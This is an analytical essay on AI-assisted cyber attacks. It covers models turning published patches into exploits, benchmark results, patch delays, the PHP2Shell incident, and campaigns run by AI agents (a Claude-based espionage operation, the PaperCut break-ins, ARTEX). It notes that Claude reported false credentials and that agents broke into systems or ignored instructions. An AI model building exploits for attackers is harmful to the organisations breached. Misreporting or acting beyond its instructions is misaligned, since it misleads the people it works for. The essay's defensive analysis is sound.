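Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down its bug reports. The company said in May that severe bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes a service that works around the company's shortage of reviewers by sending unreviewed findings straight to projects that ask for them. Maintainers hear about flaws sooner but have to reject the false alarms themselves. When VulnCheck looked, curl had judged 25 of the service's claims and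 confirmed only six as vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says that many projects are already overwhelmed and recommends the service only to those that can keep up with their severe reports.

Reports that include a working demonstration are easier to check, and the November reports to curl had one for each finding, often with a suggested patch. AI could also sort some of the reports, but Stenberg finds that it is still weak at understanding security context, which separates a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. Projects with paid staff have an advantage here. Anthropic says that business customers used another of its models to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks, whereas by late May open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws it had reported to them.

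curl has now changed its rules to cope. Since 26 October it has handled reports of low- and medium-severity flaws in public, as Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explains, so that anyone can help to assess and fix them. Over 90% of reports in the past few years fell below high severity, so this could spread out most of the work. It also lets attackers read about minor flaws before a fix exists, and two Glasswing partners found that Mythos Preview could combine minor flaws into a serious exploit.

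## The race between exploits and patches

When a software maker publishes a fix, users who haven't installed it are in more danger than before, because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. Turning that knowledge into a working exploit used to take specialists weeks. In tests by Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview did it within hours for about 40% of the flaws it tried. Most organisations still take weeks to install a fix, so AI currently helps attackers more than defenders in the period after a fix is released.

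### What a fix gives away

A patch changes the faulty part of a program, so anyone who compares the old and new versions can see roughly where the flaw was. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, call a flaw an "N-day" once it is public but some devices still lack the patch. Attackers used to need a long time to exploit these flaws. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after the relevant fix, and a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw, took about two weeks.

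Faster discovery by defenders can therefore make late updaters less safe. Suppose Ferry, the fictional file-transfer program, has 100 flaws, and a criminal group has found five and can exploit two. Ferry's maker then uses AI to find and fix all 100. Customers who update at once are safe from all of them. But the law firm that forgot its second copy still has all 100 flaws, and attackers can now work out where each one is. If they can exploit 40%, the number they can use against the firm rises from two to 40.

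In open-source projects, attackers may see a fix before users can install it, because programmers change the code in public. For the Firefox patches that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median delay between the public fix and the release was 19 days.

### How well models exploit known flaws

The scores below come from two academic benchmarks and a study by Anthropic. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported the benchmark results in May, and Anthropic's study followed in June.

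| Test | Known flaws | Conditions | Exploits by Mythos Preview | Exploits by other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 in Chrome | Patch supplied, security protections on, 300 turns | 21 | None with the standard software |
| ExploitGym | 898 in widely used software | Description and triggering input supplied, protections off, two hours | 157 | 15 by Opus 4.6 |
| Anthropic's study, Firefox | 18 | Patch supplied, part of the browser run on its own | 8 | 2 by Opus 4.8 |
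| Anthropic's study, Windows | 21 | Old and new versions supplied, no source code | 8 | None |

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, tests models on flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. It checks for 16 abilities, so a model gets credit for partial progress. The 21 in the table counts only the flaws on which the model reached the highest level, which is like taking over a browser tab. One other model reached that level on two flaws, but only with its developer's private software. Anthropic ran its own models, and the benchmark's makers checked the results.

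ExploitGym covers far more software. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of ExploitGym's 898 flaws (17%), or about 27% of the roughly 584 that Epoch AI treats as exploitable. In another 69 cases, the model took control through a flaw other than the one in the task. The main score excludes these cases, though they would also be useful to an attacker. Mythos Preview did better on ExploitBench even though the protections were on, probably because its designers chose flaws they knew or strongly suspected were exploitable.

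Anthropic's study more closely matches the position of an attacker on the day a patch comes out. In the Windows test, the model, Mythos Preview, received only what Microsoft makes public, plus the output of standard analysis tools. It had to make the flawed system crash on demand and then turn the crash into full control of the machine. It managed the first step for 18 of the 21 flaws and the second for eight. Those eight exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. In the Firefox test, it finished its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. If it had started when Mozilla posted the first of those fixes, it would have had an exploit about 18 days before the corrected browser reached users.

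Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person without expertise can now turn a month of patches into exploits in an afternoon, but the results don't quite support that. The model failed on more than half of the flaws, and specialists at Anthropic had built the test systems. The Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run a program on the machine, and the Firefox test left out the browser's other defences. A real attacker also has to find targets, reach them and avoid detection. But building exploits was the step that depended most on scarce experts, and even a 40% success rate at this price removes much of that dependence.

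These scores are from the spring, and Mythos Preview is no longer the only model at this level. The strongest models in the later British and American test on Chrome flaws did about as well.

### How many users an early exploit reaches

Suppose that every 30 days, half of the remaining unpatched users install the fix. The share still unpatched t days after the fix is released is then ½^(t/30). If an exploit appears on day t, adding up the unpatched share for every day from then on gives an average exposure of (30 / ln 2) × ½^(t/30) days per system. The table compares this with users who patch twice as fast.

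| Exploit ready | Unpatched, if half patch every 30 days | Average exposure | Unpatched, if half patch every 15 days | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | 50% | 22 days | 25% | 5 days |
| Day 4 | 91% | 39 days | 83% | 18 days |
| Day 1 | 98% | 42 days | 95% | 21 days |

Most of the damage comes from attackers getting an exploit in a few days instead of a month. Getting it by day 1 instead of day 4 adds only seven percentage points to the share of users they can reach.

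Patching twice as fast would cancel out the change in average exposure, since 21 days is slightly less than the original 22. This helps if attackers work through their victims slowly, but much less if they can attack everyone at once, because 95% of systems would still be unpatched on day 1. Automation makes simultaneous attacks more likely.

Real users don't all follow one curve. If 80% of Ferry's customers updated automatically within a day and the rest never did, an exploit on day 4 would reach the same 20% as one on day 30. Faster exploits most affect users in between, such as the hospital group that tests each patch for two weeks. It would be safe from an exploit that took a month, but one that took four days would leave it exposed for ten days.

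### Current speeds of attack and repair

Exploiting software flaws has become the most common way into a network, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). It accounted for 31% of breaches, overtaking stolen credentials for the first time in the annual report's 19 years. TechTarget reports that the figure was 20% the year before. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) dates the incidents to between November 2024 and October 2025, too early for AI models like Mythos Preview to have caused the rise.

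TechTarget also gives the report's figures for how organisations dealt with the known-exploited flaws in the KEV catalogue:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| KEV flaws facing the median organisation | 11 | 16 |
| Share fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to fix | 32 days | 43 days |

Multiplying the first two rows gives about four fully fixed flaws per organisation in each year. This estimate is rough, since it combines a median with an overall share, but it suggests that organisations patched about as much as before while the amount they needed to patch grew by almost half. Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes a similar pattern in the same report, with more warnings and no improvement in fixing them. Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026) quotes the view that there are "too many vulnerabilities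 and not enough time for patching all of them".

The 43-day figure probably understates the delay, because it can hardly include repairs that were never finished, and organisations fully fixed only about a quarter of the flaws. The example above, in which half of users patch within 30 days, is therefore somewhat optimistic for ordinary organisations.

Figures for attackers are patchier. Xiao and colleagues report that in 2020 the security firm Mandiant analysed 25 flaws and found that 16 took a month or more to exploit. Verizon now says that AI is shrinking the time from months to hours. Moses reports on Amazon's security blog that attackers tried to exploit React2Shell, a flaw in a popular tool for building websites, within hours of its disclosure in December 2025. But famous flaws attract the quickest attackers, so such cases are weak evidence about the typical flaw. The figures also depend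 on whether researchers time the first attempt or the first success, which can be far apart.

### PHP, October 2026

About 70% of websites whose programming language is known use PHP. In August 2026, researchers from the security firms Calif and Wiz, working with an OpenAI project called Patch the Planet, found two critical flaws in PHP that could let an outsider take over a web server. The PHP Foundation planned to publish the fixes on 21 October, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026). On 20 October, someone leaked details on an internet forum.

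At least one attacker seems to have already known about the PHP flaws. Moses reports that MadPot, Amazon's network of decoy computers for recording attacks, captured an attempt to exploit them on 17 October, three days before the leak. The attempt came through a commercial anonymising network, which Amazon took as a sign of a real attacker rather than a researcher. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaws. An earlier private leak or an independent discovery could explain this, and no public evidence shows that the attacker used AI.

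Cloudflare saw thousands of exploitation attempts in the ten hours before disclosure, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions. French public bodies and the University of Vienna took websites offline while they patched. Banks in Japan did the same, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026).

Very few of the attempts worked. On 22 October, German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attacks. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes 35 successes by 26 October, all on decoy machines that a researcher had set up to be easy to attack. Palo Alto Networks had linked a break-in at a European government agency to PHP, but withdrew the claim. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted 209,276 attempts on the company's own decoys by 28 October,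 two of which succeeded. Many of the others may have reached machines that weren't vulnerable.

That same day, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that attackers with links to China had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network connected to the US government. After Palo Alto Networks' retraction, early claims about who got in through PHP deserve some caution.

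The first attempt to exploit the PHP flaws came four days before disclosure, and the first success confirmed by GreyNoise came seven days after it. Depending on which is counted, users appear to have had either no time to patch or a week. Most did get several days, because the flaws were hard to exploit reliably, which Adrian Sanabria, a security analyst, considered lucky. The firms Calif and Trail of Bits reportedly had working exploits within days and kept them private.

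### Why attackers leave most critical flaws alone

In 2025 the CVE catalogue gained about 4,000 flaws rated critical, while the KEV catalogue, which lists flaws known to have been exploited, gained about 240, or one for every 17. One explanation is that attackers lack the skilled labour to exploit the rest. If so, AI could help them exploit thousands more.

The two numbers aren't exactly comparable. KEV additions include older and lower-rated flaws, so attackers are known to have used fewer than 240 of that year's critical flaws. But the list misses attacks that nobody noticed.

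Other explanations account for part of the gap. A critical rating mainly describes how much damage an exploit could do, and many critical flaws are in programs with few users. Attackers also have other ways in, and by Verizon's figures 69% of breaches started without exploiting a software flaw. A gang with one good exploit for a popular product may already have more victims than it can handle.

The PHP flaws show that some flaws are hard to exploit even with plenty of people and AI models working on them. An executive at the security firm watchTowr described "the entire industry throwing their token budgets at PHP2Shell", yet SC Media UK found no mass exploitation after almost a week.

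But some of the flaws that attackers ignore are within reach of AI. Microsoft rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's study as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of the 14, and it took full control through at least one in Microsoft's lowest category. Xiao and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's ratings reflect what human researchers find worthwhile.

Cheap labour could greatly increase the number of exploits. In the Windows test, trying to build an exploit cost about $750 per flaw, including failures. As a rough estimate, trying all 4,000 critical flaws at that price would cost about $3 million and, at the same success rate, produce some 1,500 exploits, six times the number of KEV additions. The success rate would surely vary, since the study covered only one type of flaw in one product. A state could easily afford the $3 million, but no ordinary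 criminal group would want exploits for hundreds of obscure programs unless it could also automate the attacks.

There is no sign yet that AI has closed the gap between the number of vulnerabilities disclosed and the number exploited. VulnCheck found that attackers had used 2 of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, or about 0.5%. That is roughly the ratio of KEV additions (240) to CVEs (about 48,000) in 2025, although the two counts use different standards and few attackers had a model like Mythos Preview at the time. Limited labour probably explains a substantial part of the gap, though not all of it. A several-fold rise in KEV additions over the next few years would support that view, but if the count stayed flat after such models had spread, that would point to lack of demand or technical difficulty.

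### What holds up a patch

The first problem for many organisations is finding out whether a flaw affects them. When the PHP fixes came out, operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the right package and how to tell whether it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The council's part-time technician might know about the main website but not about the PHP in a meeting-room booking system that a supplier installed years ago.

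Organisations then have to test the patch and find a time to install it. A hospital may accept a small risk of intrusion this week to avoid a small risk that a faulty update takes down its records system today. Waiting made more sense when attackers took a month to develop an exploit.

Old software may have no patch. Poireault reports that the PHP flaws go back to version 5.4, but the official fixes cover only version 8.2 and later. Users of earlier versions have to upgrade, which can break websites that rely on old features. Sanabria points out that PHP also runs inside twelve-year-old home routers, storage devices and company appliances. He considers these low risk as long as untrusted networks can't reach them, and would patch public websites first.

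Industrial and medical equipment takes the longest to patch. Xiao and colleagues list as reasons fixed maintenance windows, software that only the manufacturer can change, and guarantees that the equipment will keep running. If a water company can stop a pump controller only twice a year, a patch released at a random time will wait three months on average. An exploit that arrives in four days instead of 30 makes little difference to that controller, since even the slower exploit would leave it unprotected for most of the wait. However, an exploit is now much more likely to exist at all.

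Some weaknesses aren't bugs in a program, so no update removes them everywhere. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on a public number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who recovers the primes can impersonate the key's owner. Many old systems still use 1024-bit RSA keys, which are about 309 digits long. After 2013, US government standards barred agencies from creating new signatures with keys this short, because computers and factoring methods kept improving.

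To replace such a key, its owner has to create a longer one, and every system that trusts the old key has to accept the new one. Some devices have the old key built in and use it to check that updates are genuine, so even the update that would replace the key depends on it. A new key also can't protect encrypted messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded. An advance in factoring, by people or AI, weakens every remaining 1024-bit key at once, but the owners have to replace them one by one.

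### Automatic updates, AI-written patches and coordinated release

Automatic updates do the most to shorten the patch gap, because they don't rely on each user to notice a warning. Firefox downloads fixes in the background and needs only a restart to apply them. Mozilla has also moved its small releases from monthly to roughly weekly, which cuts the average wait for a finished fix from about two weeks to three or four days. Microsoft can install some urgent Windows fixes without a restart.

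Even a good automatic update system is slow compared with an exploit that takes hours to develop. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for managing updates in organisations, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of devices and forces a restart only on day 11. Xiao and colleagues calculate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight Windows exploits before any of those devices received the update. The delay is partly deliberate, because releasing a patch to a few machines first limits the damage if it is faulty. Sending it to everyone at once would leave attackers less time, but a faulty update could then cause a worldwide outage. It may now be worth taking more of that risk for flaws that outsiders can exploit over the internet. A week's delay is easier to justify when an attacker must already have access to exploit the flaw, and it is still far shorter than the 43 days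 that organisations typically need to patch.

AI-written patches shorten a different delay, the time between discovering a flaw and publishing a fix. The flaw spends less time as a zero-day, but someone still has to install the patch. If organisations can fully fix only a certain number of flaws a year, getting patches faster mostly lengthens their queue. AI-written patches could help more with unsupported software. For example, a model might adapt the official PHP fix to an old version so that the owner wouldn't have to rebuild the website, though the owner would still have to trust and test the result.

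AI's ability to build exploits can also help organisations decide what to patch first. If a software maker ran a strong model on each flaw before releasing the fix, it could warn users about the flaws the model exploited. A failed attempt would be weaker evidence of how exploitable a flaw is, since another model might succeed. The warnings would be most useful to an organisation that has 16 known-exploited flaws and time to fix four.

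Coordinated release means keeping a flaw secret until the fix is ready and then telling everyone at once. It gives hosting companies and other large suppliers time to prepare, but each person who knows the secret might leak it. If each person has a 0.01% chance of leaking it each day, the chance of a leak over 60 days is about 11% when 20 people know and about 70% when 200 do. AI makes each leak more dangerous, because a vague hint may be enough for a model to find the flaw. Software makers therefore have reason to tell fewer people and release fixes sooner, even if some suppliers are less prepared on release day.

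Xiao and colleagues think having fewer flaws to patch is a more lasting solution. Programming languages such as Rust prevent many of the memory errors behind serious exploits, and protections built into processors and operating systems can make whole groups of flaws much harder to use. Both approaches protect people who are slow to update, if they already have the newer software or hardware. Rewriting old programs takes years, though AI may speed it up, and the routers and pump controllers already in service will keep running the old code until someone replaces them.

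## AI-run attacks recorded so far

AI has done most of the work in attacks on hundreds of real organisations. The known damage is modest, and public data do not yet show whether the total number of attacks has risen. AI models have also broken into real systems during their developers' tests, without an attacker directing them.

### When an attack pays

Cheap attempts can pay even when most of them fail. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, each success has to cover c/p in attempts on average. It also has to cover the work that follows a break-in, such as negotiating with the victim and hiding the money. If that work costs s, a target is worth attacking when the gain, G, is large enough:

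G > c/p + s

The table compares a skilled team with AI agents, using invented figures.

| | Skilled team | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt (c) | $6,000 | $30 |
| Chance of success (p) | 30% | 3% |
| Cost of attempts per success (c/p) | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost of collecting the money (s) | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Smallest gain worth pursuing | $25,000 | $6,000 |

The agents succeed only a tenth as often as the skilled team, but they make it worthwhile to attack much smaller targets, such as a town council that could pay a ransom of $10,000.

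In this example, making the agents free would lower the smallest worthwhile gain only from $6,000 to $5,000, because attackers would still need people to collect the money. Staff also limit the number of victims, since a gang that can handle only ten ransom negotiations a month earns little extra from breaking into two hundred networks. More attempts may also increase the risk of arrest, which the formula leaves out.

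Specialisation avoids part of this problem. In the ChinaTalk interview, Saxe said that some groups write ransomware, others break into networks and sell the access, and others buy that access and extort the victims. Groups that sell access don't have to negotiate with victims, so they gain the most from cheap break-ins. But if the buyers are short of staff, a glut of access may lower its price before it leads to many more ransom demands.

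For a state, the gain is usually information or disruption, and the main limit may be the number of trained operators.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. Anthropic closed the accounts and notified affected organisations, but it didn't name them or quantify the damage.

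If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, the same staff can run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because someone had to check Claude's results. Claude sometimes reported login details that didn't work or claimed to have uncovered secrets that were public information.

Only Anthropic could see everything Claude had done, and security researchers complained that it published too little for them to check its account. The company had some incentive to describe AI as powerful because it also sells AI for defence, but it was admitting that its own product had carried out attacks. The broad account is therefore more credible than the exact percentage, which depends on how the work is counted.

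### The PaperCut campaign

A year after Anthropic detected that campaign, a single attacker used AI to break into more than ten times as many organisations as the espionage group had targeted. The attacker exploited flaws in PaperCut, a printer-management program whose customers include many schools. Its maker released emergency patches in late August 2026 and confirmed that attackers were exploiting two flaws (Markovic, 2026, *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations*). GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild*, the original account of the PaperCut attacks, dates this attacker's work on the flaws to 31 August, so the victims seem to have been customers who hadn't yet installed the patches.

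The attacker, probably a Russian speaker, set up a private test network, drew up lists of targets and chose which countries to avoid. AI helped develop the exploits, and AI agents then did most of the work of breaking in. The attacker went from an empty workspace to the first real victim in under four hours, and had full control of a victim's network two hours later. The agents broke into at least 440 PaperCut servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.

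At one point the agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. Once an exploit works reliably, though, an ordinary program can run it against a long list of targets. In 2003 the Slammer worm, which used no AI, infected tens of thousands of servers in about ten minutes. The four hours of preparation are better evidence of what AI added, and so is the work inside individual networks, which differ from one another. At one American high school, the agents went from first access to full control in seven minutes.

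They rarely got that far, however:

| What the attacker obtained | Organisations | Share of the 395 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a PaperCut server | 395 | 100% |
| Login details | 280 | 71% |
| Secrets from the operating system or network | 147 | 37% |
| Full control of the network | 12 | 3% |

These counts measure access and stolen secrets, not the harm that followed. GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker meant to sell the access or use it for data theft or ransom. The 280 sets of login details could be valuable either way, unless the victims changed them in time.

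Schools and other educational organisations made up 204 of the victims. GreyNoise attributes this to PaperCut's customer base, not to a decision to attack schools. This fits the economics, since few schools would be worth a month of an expert's time, but an agent can try hundreds.

The agents also ignored some of their instructions. The attacker had listed 28 countries to avoid, most in the former Soviet region, but GreyNoise found victims in several of them, including Russia and Kazakhstan. Russian-speaking criminals usually avoid victims at home because local police are then more likely to tolerate them. An agent that can't reliably follow this rule endangers its owner, so some criminals may supervise their agents more closely and run fewer attacks.

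### ARTEX and the attacks of autumn 2026

Much of the evidence from the autumn concerns ARTEX, a free program released in July 2026 that lets a language model attack computer systems after a person gives it a goal in ordinary language. Its developer said it was for authorised security tests. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), criminals and other attackers have misused it since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals and many other organisations. Some intrusions took under three hours from choosing a target to gaining high-level access.

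ARTEX runs on other developers' models. It can use the best American ones, but the attackers whose systems researchers examined mostly used cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so these attacks didn't depend on frontier capability. ARTEX automates an attack from surveying the target to copying its data, but people still choose the targets and supervise the runs, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

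In South Korea, attackers using ARTEX took personal information about roughly 67,000 people from financial institutions. The damage in another case is less clear. In an alert on 13 November, the FBI said an ARTEX attack on customers of a backup service had given access to more than 2,250 of those customers' own clients. The version reprinted six days later in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins. The weaker claim is safer, because the attempts may have failed.

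The most prominent victim was the European Commission, which on 22 October detected the first signs of an attack. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Commission's personnel systems, including payroll and medical reimbursements, were disrupted for more than ten days. The Commission had taken several services offline as a precaution, which may have caused some of the disruption. It found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand. It called the incident an "AI-generated cyber campaign" but didn't name the tool. Politico reported that EU investigators had identified the tool as ARTEX.

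Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026) describes the October attack as the first cyberattack using an AI tool that the EU had reported. But the Commission had already disclosed two other cyber incidents in 2026, so it might have suffered another even without ARTEX.

The FBI widened its warning on 5 December with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which describes ARTEX as one example of a shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks", with government and law enforcement among the targets. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) explains that the bureau uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence because of a presidential order, so the title doesn't mean that the FBI has found an AI beyond human ability. Skinner also reports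 that the US agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

News of these attacks coincided with a run of large technical failures in the United States, including a Microsoft outage, problems at several banks and a nationwide halt to flights. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found that officials had linked none of these failures to the program, so they don't belong in a tally of AI attacks unless new evidence appears.

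### The Binance theft

By far the largest loss in which AI might have played a part was the theft of more than $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on or about 29 October 2026. American agencies blamed a North Korean state group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). Binance was investigating an engineer's compromised laptop (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*).

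It is unclear how much AI contributed, if at all. Greig reports that the thieves moved the money through thousands of transactions that looked automated, but a simple program can do that too. North Korean hackers also carried out very large thefts before capable AI agents existed, such as taking roughly $600 million in 2022 from Ronin, a network behind an online game.

The attack would also have been worthwhile without cheap labour. Even if it had cost $10 million and had only a 1% chance of success, the expected gain would have been $63 million. Despite its size, the theft is therefore weak evidence that AI is turning more people into successful attackers.

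### More attacks, or more attacks that use AI

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September 2026 that software makers had been releasing patches at record rates since June, but that observers had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Experts had still not seen one by 3 November, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). On 24 November, the UK's NCSC said in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

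These statements can all be true, because the NCSC was describing only the attacks that use AI. Suppose criminals launch 1,000 attacks a month and use AI in 20 of them. If they later use it in 100 of the 1,000, AI-assisted attacks rise fivefold while the total stays the same.

The NCSC gave no figures showing how much of this has happened. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the agency, the AI agents' tools gave them nothing a typical attacker lacked. Some substitution therefore seems likely, but the agency also found that the agents were faster, more thorough and cheap to run, which gives attackers a reason to launch more attacks. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the attacker a foothold for later use.

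There was also little reason to expect attacks to rise in step with patches. Software makers are issuing record numbers of patches because they are fixing record numbers of flaws, many of them newly found. But the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses in the AI-assisted attacks were new, and that good basic security could have prevented nearly all of the attacks. An agent that finds a forgotten password in minutes doesn't need a new flaw to break in. The PaperCut campaign shows, however, that attackers do exploit some new flaws quickly.

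### Why a rise could be hard to see

Part of the explanation is delay. ARTEX came out in July and the PaperCut attacker began work on 31 August, so attacks had only a few weeks to accumulate by 22 September. Ransomware groups may also spend months inside a network before they demand money, according to Saxe. If the PaperCut attacker sold stolen login details in September, the resulting ransom demands might not come until winter. Disclosure takes time too. The European Commission confirmed its October attack four weeks after detecting it, and only after Politico had reported it. A spokesman said that publicity about defensive measures could make them less effective.

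Many victims never report an attack, so reports could miss much of the increase if AI leads attackers to target smaller organisations. Suppose attackers hit 100 large organisations a month, and half of them report it. Suppose AI then enables attackers to hit 100 small organisations a month as well, of which only 5% have the staff to notice and report an intrusion. Attacks would double, but reports would rise by only 10%, from 50 to 55.

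Reports can also rise faster than attacks. The FBI's alert of 13 November explained how to recognise ARTEX, so organisations may now identify attacks they would previously have attributed to a person or never noticed. The NCSC dates the rise from September, before the alert, but victims may have recognised some of the early attacks only later.

Many of the best-known cases come from companies that sell protection and choose which incidents to publish. Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 1,500 security professionals, found that 87% were seeing more AI-driven threats. Darktrace sells AI-based defence, and professionals often can't tell whether AI wrote a convincing fraudulent email, so the survey is better evidence of what they believe than of how many attacks use AI. It also appeared in April, before ARTEX existed.

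GreyNoise also has something to sell, but its PaperCut figures deserve more weight because they are specific, and PaperCut's maker separately confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaws. Even so, one accurately described campaign doesn't show how common such campaigns are. The NCSC and the FBI have no product to sell, and their warnings are the best evidence that AI-assisted attacks have become more common, although neither warning included a count of incidents.

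Counts of the software itself don't measure attacks either. ThreatRoundup cites a search that found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels between June and late November. About 90% of them first appeared after the developer withdrew the program on 8 October. People clearly kept using it after that, but some of them were researchers and authorised testers.

### Which figures could settle the question

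The UK has a useful official baseline. The NCSC handled 204 nationally significant attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. That increase came before ARTEX existed, so another large one wouldn't by itself show that AI was responsible. In spring 2026, NCSC head Richard Horne said the rate had held fairly steady at about four a week, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026).

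At four incidents a week, the expected total for a quarter is 52. If incidents occur independently, that total has a standard deviation of about seven, so it could easily be 14 higher or lower by chance. A real rise of less than about 28% would then be hard to detect from a single quarter's figures.

The British count would also miss many of the attacks that AI makes worthwhile, because an incident such as a break-in at one school is unlikely to be classed as nationally significant. The most serious incidents often involve attackers who were already fairly skilled without AI. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed about three-quarters were linked to states.

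Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* cites Verizon's figures as evidence that AI is making attackers more dangerous. But the share of breaches that began with an exploited flaw rose too early to reflect the tools that spread in 2026. That share can also rise without attackers exploiting more flaws, if other kinds of breach become less common.

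Saxe draws on an FBI report for his view that AI has done little extra damage so far, but he considers the evidence incomplete. As far as he knows, neither the US government nor any friendly government has a body that tracks how attackers are using AI. He was looking for someone to run such an organisation, so he has an interest in pointing out the gap, though the lack of numbers in the official warnings supports his case.

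Insurance claims could provide a better test, because an insurer knows the number and size of the organisations it covers. If AI makes small targets worthwhile, claims per thousand customers should rise faster among small organisations than among large ones from autumn 2026. A flaw in one product popular with small organisations could produce the same pattern, so investigators would also need to find automated tools in a growing share of cases. If the number of ransom payments rose while the typical payment shrank, attackers would probably be reaching smaller victims.

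Total losses would be much less useful, because one large theft can add as much to the total as a great many small ones. The $6.3 billion taken from Binance equals 630,000 ransoms of $10,000.

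## How quickly frontier capability spreads

The attackers who used ARTEX mostly ran cheap models from DeepSeek, not the frontier models that do best in tests. But cheap models improve too, so almost anyone will later be able to do what only a few companies' models can do today. In 2026 this took about five to seven months. Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April, and by early November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that attacks test networks as well as Anthropic's best model of June.

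### Why free use matters

In the formula for the period of exposure, H + D − L, L is how long attackers wait for a new skill. The most important delay runs from the first model with the skill to the first open-weight model with it. A second company selling a model with the skill doesn't necessarily end the wait, because a criminal who uses a closed model works through its developer's servers, where the developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close the account. Once the weights are public, nobody can do these things or recall the copies.

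This delay is only a rough guide to L. The espionage group of 2025 broke into several organisations with a closed model before Anthropic stopped it, and a thief who stole a model's weights wouldn't have to wait. But most attackers would have to rent servers to run the largest open models. K3.1 Pro, for example, has nearly three trillion parameters, which take up well over a terabyte of memory.

### How far open models trail

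AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) measured how far open models lag behind closed ones by matching each open model to the earlier closed model it most resembled. AISI gave each model five attempts per task on 70 of its narrow hacking tasks. The easiest 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, while the hardest eight usually need more than ten years of it. AISI also ran the models on The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

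GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched the best closed models of February on narrow tasks at every level of difficulty, a lag of four months. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks. In AISI's internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind.

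The open models were also much cheaper. A run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far as the others, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

Other measures give similar lags. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that the newer GLM-5.3 matches the level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier on an index of hacking tests. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Open models therefore seem to be somewhat further behind in hacking than in general ability.

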